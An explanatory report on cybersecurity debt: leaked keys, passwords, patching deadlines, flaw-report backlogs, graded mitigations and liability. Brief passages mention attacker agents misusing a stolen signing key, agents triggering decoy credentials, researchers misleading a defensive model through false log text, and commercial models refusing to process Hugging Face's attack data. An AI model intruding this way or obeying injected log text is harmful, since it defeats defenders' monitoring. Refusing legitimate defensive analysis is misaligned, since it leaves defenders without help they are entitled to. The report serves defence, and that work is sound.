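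**Short-lived keys** can replace the permanent keys that programs store. A program requests a new key from an identity service whenever it starts work. The service checks which machine sent the request and issues a key that expires in, say, an hour. A copy found in an old file next year is then useless, even if nobody noticed the leak. Long-lived secrets are a large part of the problem, making up 60% of the policy breaches that GitGuardian counted. However, a thief who acts within two minutes of the key being issued still has 58 minutes of access. An intruder who controls the machine can keep requesting new keys, and one who steals the identity service's own signing key can issue them at will. Agents inside OpenAI used a stolen signing key in much this way in July 2026.

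**Screening for breached passwords.** A website can refuse a password on a list of leaked ones without revealing it to whoever keeps the list. With Have I Been Pwned's service, the site calculates a hash of the password, sends only the first five characters, and gets back the endings of all the listed hashes that start with them. The site then looks for a match itself. Each character has 16 possible values, so there are 16⁵ = 1,048,576 different beginnings. A list of 1.3 billion passwords would return about 1,240 endings per query on average, and the service couldn't tell which of them, if any, the site was checking.

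Screening passwords against a list of leaked ones makes credential stuffing less productive, but it misses newly stolen passwords until someone adds them to the list. Warnings alone have a limited effect, since most warnings from Google's browser extension didn't lead to a new password. A site that forces a change will do better, but it will also lock out some customers who have lost access to their email.

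Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, so most leaked passwords are not enough to log in, even if nobody knows they have leaked. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft estimated that it cut the risk of compromise by 98.56% for business accounts whose credentials had leaked. At that rate, an attacker would need about 70 times as many leaked passwords to break into the same number of accounts. The true effect could be smaller, because Microsoft sells this protection and customers who turn it on may be more careful in other ways. The Snowflake and FortiGate break-ins support the finding, since the intruders got in where there was no second factor. Multi-factor authentication does not solve the problem of leaked software keys or stolen login sessions.

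A passkey replaces the password with a pair of linked keys that the user's device creates separately for each website. The device or a password manager keeps the private key, and the website stores the public one. At login, the site sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. A thief who copies the website's database can't log in with the public keys, and the user has no password to reuse elsewhere. The browser also releases a signature only to the web address the passkey belongs to, so a fake login page can't get one.

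The best evidence for passkeys comes from security keys, small devices that work on the same principle. Thomas and Moscicki reported for Google in 2019 that codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones, while nobody who relied only on security keys fell victim. But passkeys don't stop an infostealer from copying an open session. Many sites also keep the old password as a fallback, so an attacker can still use a password that leaked in 2016 even after the customer adds a passkey.

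**Decoy credentials.** Researchers plant fake keys to study thieves, and an owner can plant them as alarms. No honest program has a reason to use a decoy, so any attempt is a strong sign of an intruder. Suppose a server holds 20 keys, five of them decoys, and an agent tries four at random. The chance that it avoids every decoy is

(15 × 14 × 13 × 12) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ≈ 0.28,

so it sets off the alarm 72% of the time. An agent that tries all 20 always does. Decoys are therefore most useful against an attacker who tries everything, and some agents in the AGENTCYBERRANGE tests did trigger decoy machines. An agent that learns to recognise decoys would do better, and somebody still has to respond to the alarm.

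### Choosing what to patch, and patching by default

CISA's June 2026 directive is the most developed official attempt to prioritize repairs. It tells agencies to patch by risk, not by severity score (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). Its three-day deadline, which agencies must adopt by 7 December 2026, applies only to flaws that meet all four of the directive's risk criteria. Satter reports that an agency can fix the machine, disable it or take it off the internet. In return, CISA lets agencies defer lower-risk repairs.

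In the worst cases, agencies must also check whether anyone broke in before the patch. A patch alone wouldn't remove intruders like the React2Keys attackers, who left themselves another way in.

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It objects that agencies may lack reliable information on whether an attack can run automatically, and that the guidance doesn't cover flaws without a patch or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. These serious gaps affect new flaws more than old ones. If a flaw has been in the catalogue for a year, the system's owner has a patch and knows that attackers exploit the flaw.

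CISA can also set shorter deadlines than its own rule does. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on Tuesday 27 October 2026 that it had given federal agencies until that Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Organisations in Verizon's data typically took much longer, about six weeks.

If nobody can patch everything in time, owners can still try to show quickly that a flaw doesn't affect them. Atkinson suggests checking whether the flawed component is present, whether an attacker can reach it, and whether another control already blocks the attack. He also suggests that organisations track how many findings they close by proving they aren't affected and how many by patching. FIRST estimates that the number of flaws needing action stayed almost flat in 2026, but this assumes that its predictions of exploitation still hold now that attackers have agents.

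Automatic updates remove the need to decide whether to install each patch. Lbath and colleagues cite research on 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates patched half within 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. They also cite a study of tools that propose updates to third-party components. Projects accepted 65% of the security updates, and only 3% prevented the program from building. These results suggest that owners exaggerate the danger of updating, though a program that builds can still malfunction later.

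Even 27 days is much longer than the median of two to five days between a CVE record and a CISA listing. Automatic updates also carry a risk, because one bad update can reach many machines at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Malware such as Shai-Hulud spreads through software packages that other programs may fetch automatically. A hospital might reasonably let office laptops update automatically but test patches for its booking system before installing them.

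Some equipment will never get another update. CISA's February 2026 directive covers unsupported devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and routers. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, federal agencies had three months to list the devices, and have one year to replace those whose support had already ended and 18 months to remove the rest they identified. An agency could therefore run a known unpatchable device until the middle of 2027. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), written with the FBI and the NCSC, urges everyone else to do the same, and to install the last available version while they wait. Such a deadline can clear the debt completely, because attackers can't get in through a device that has been removed. But CISA can't impose it on a household, a small firm or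 a town's water company.

### More findings than fixes

Flaws have become so easy to find that many programmes are now limited by how quickly they can fix them. Lbath and colleagues compared what happened to flaw reports that reached code owners in different ways.

| Programme | How it reports flaws | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Through the owner's own workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
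| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| XBOW | In bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

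Outside maintainers fixed 5% to 26% of flaws reported in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of those reported by curated programmes, which send fewer, selected reports. AI didn't create this gap, because the figures for syzbot, an automated Linux kernel tester, cover 2019 to 2023, before language models were finding many flaws. The programmes also differ in how severe, recent and valid their reports are, so the table can't prove that curation causes the higher rate.

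Bulk reporting can produce many fixes even when only a small share of reports is fixed. The four bulk programmes in the table that use AI produced 1,265 fixes, about ten times as many as Big Sleep and FuzzingBrain together. Another 7,000 of their reports remain unfixed, though some are probably invalid and maintainers may still be working on others.

The quality of reports seems to be less of a problem than it was. In 2025 only about 5% of the reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, proved genuine, and its maintainer later stopped paying rewards. By October 2026 the maintainer was describing a high volume of good reports. But volunteers may be no better off with genuine reports than with the same number of false ones, because each genuine report needs a fix, a test and a release.

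A private report adds less danger than its age suggests only if outsiders are unlikely to find the same flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, but that estimate dates from 2017, when finding flaws took scarce skill. In October 2026, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug discovered with a language model as already public. If they are right to assume that others will find such bugs, attackers can also find the flaws in a backlog of private reports.

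Companies that own the code they scan have done better, and three vendors report shipping many times more fixes than before. These companies don't have to persuade an outsider to act, and the people who find a flaw can ask the people who wrote the code. But the vendors' customers then have more patches to install. British financial firms told the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, that AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws beyond their ability to respond.

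### Which defences have evidence behind them

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed mitigations. A strong grade requires a confirmed improvement in security in real deployment, and a moderate grade requires some measured result on real software. For both grades, the evidence can't come from a vendor alone. They graded all other evidence as weak.

| Mitigation | Evidence | Main result |
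|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe programming languages | Strong | Memory errors fell from 76% of Android platform flaws in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 |
| Removing code that attackers can reach | Moderate | Trimming the Linux kernel removed 50–85% of what was exposed |
| Scanning one's own code | Moderate | Three vendors shipped many times more fixes |
| AI-written patches with human review | Moderate | Maintainers accepted 69% of one programme's patches |
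| Automatic updates of components | Moderate | Projects accepted 65%, and 3% broke the build |
| Updating by default | Moderate | Half of machines patched in 27 days, against 41 |
| Dividing software into compartments | Moderate | Reports of one type of Chrome flaw fell from nine to two in six months |
| Mathematical proofs written with AI | Weak | One vendor proved that parts of 123 libraries can't crash on limited inputs |
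| Requiring proof with each flaw report | Weak | No measured effect |
| Automatic checking of patches | Weak | An AI judge agreed with careful human review in 85% of cases |
| Giving users and programs minimal access | Weak | No measured effect |
| Isolating systems that can't be patched | Weak | No measured effect |
| Running independently written versions | Weak | AI-written versions gave 43% of the ideal benefit on a benchmark |
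| AI-assisted detection and response | Weak | In one scenario, AI missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts |
| Access controls on AI models | Weak | No measured effect on misuse |

In total, one grade is strong, six are moderate and eight are weak. The grades rate the evidence, so a weak grade doesn't mean that a measure fails. For example, disconnecting an old machine from the internet almost certainly makes it harder to attack from there, but nobody has measured how much harm this prevents in practice.

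Memory-safe languages, the only measure with a strong grade, do little for the existing backlog. They prevent a common type of mistake, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of the computer's memory. Android benefited mainly because its programmers wrote new code in them. Language models have so far translated old programs of at most a few thousand lines into such a language, while an operating system has millions.

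None of the table's sources tested the mitigations against attackers who use AI, so the measured benefits may not carry over. The benefits of cancelling keys and installing patches are more likely to, because these steps remove an opening however capable the attacker is. Detection is less likely to hold up, because it relies on recognising behaviour that an agent can change, and researchers have already misled a defensive model by putting false text in the logs it reads. Dividing software into compartments falls in between, because it works only while attackers can't chain the flaws that lead from one compartment to the next.

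### Giving capable models to defenders first

AI companies try to give defenders a head start by restricting their most capable models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber let vetted organisations look for flaws before the public gets similar tools. Meserole told the US Congress that giving defenders these abilities first is one of the most effective responses. The early partners did find flaws, and independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they had assessed by May 2026. But Atkinson notes that fewer than 1% of the flaws found had patches at the time of Anthropic's first update.

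Defenders have a head start until an open-weight model catches up, which evaluators estimate will take roughly four to eight months. Vendors in coordinated disclosure take a median of 96 to 119 days to release a fix, and organisations take another 43 days to install fixes for flaws that CISA lists, for a total of 139 to 162 days, or about five months. Four months would give a typical vendor just enough time to release a fix, but customers would still be exposed. Eight months would also give a typical customer time to install it. Many organisations take much longer than the median, and the total excludes the time a vendor needs to find the flaw.

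Defenders have a better chance with old flaws and leaked keys, because they can already patch the flaws and cancel the keys. Owners could use even four months well if they knew the time was limited. Lbath and colleagues advise partners with early access to search their most exposed code first, and everyone else to assume attackers will have the same abilities.

Meserole blames part of the problem on adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers without permission. The copy gains abilities without the original's safeguards. If open-weight models catch up largely through distillation, stopping it would lengthen the head start. Meserole's testimony doesn't estimate how much distillation contributes, and he represents an industry body whose members include companies whose models are being copied.

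Restrictions also affect defenders outside the programmes. Hugging Face had to analyse the July attack with an open-weight model after commercial models refused to process the data. Small operators in water, health care and local government, which Meserole considers especially exposed, are less likely than large software companies to have staff who can apply for access and use it. Open-weight models help both these operators and the criminals who attack them, but the operators need a manager's permission to shut a server down for repairs, which can delay them.

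### Who should pay

When an organisation leaves a weakness in place, other people often suffer the harm. Suppose a payroll company can fix a flaw for $20,000. If it does nothing, it expects to lose $5,000 in business, while the employees whose data it holds expect to lose $100,000. The repair is worth making overall, but the company saves money by leaving the flaw alone. If it had to compensate the employees for more than 15% of their losses, fixing the flaw would cost it less than leaving it.

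Such liability is hard to apply to security debt. An employee whose password leaked from three companies may never learn which leak led to the theft. A vendor can blame the customer for not installing a patch, and the customer can blame the patch for breaking something. It makes sense to put each duty on whoever can remove the weakness most easily. That is usually the issuer for a key in a recognisable format, the maker for a product flaw, and the owner for a patch that is already available. The EU has moved towards duties for makers. Its 2024 Cyber Resilience Act requires them to provide security updates during a support period, and its new product liability rules let consumers claim for some kinds of harm caused by missing updates.

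Free software doesn't fit this scheme, because a volunteer who maintains a library used by thousands of companies earns nothing from it. A threat of liability might make the volunteer stop. Lbath and colleagues advise funders to pay for review and patches rather than more findings, and they advise people who search for flaws with AI to send only confirmed reports, each with a proposed fix. Companies that profit from the library, or from the models that find its flaws, are better able to pay for this work than the maintainer.

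Most official demands have limited reach. CISA's directives bind only US federal civilian agencies, though agencies must review their contracts so that suppliers can help them comply. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, is making matching rules mandatory from 7 December. Cloud companies often run the same systems for private customers, so those customers may benefit too.

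The British approach relies more on advice. WA SOC's *Baseline for Vulnerability Management* quotes the NCSC's first principle of vulnerability management, which is to update by default, as soon as possible and ideally automatically. In May 2026 the agency told organisations to prepare for a wave of patches. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that it wanted them to start with internet-facing systems and warned that some old technology may no longer be viable. It also advised larger organisations to seek assurance from their suppliers, according to Computer Weekly. The advice became more urgent after agents solved the Zero Energy range. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the 1 December post told IT teams to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours.

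The NCSC has also called for urgent investment in resilience. Advice can persuade an organisation to invest if a break-in would cost it money, but the payroll company in the example already knows about its flaw and has decided that fixing it would cost more than it would save.
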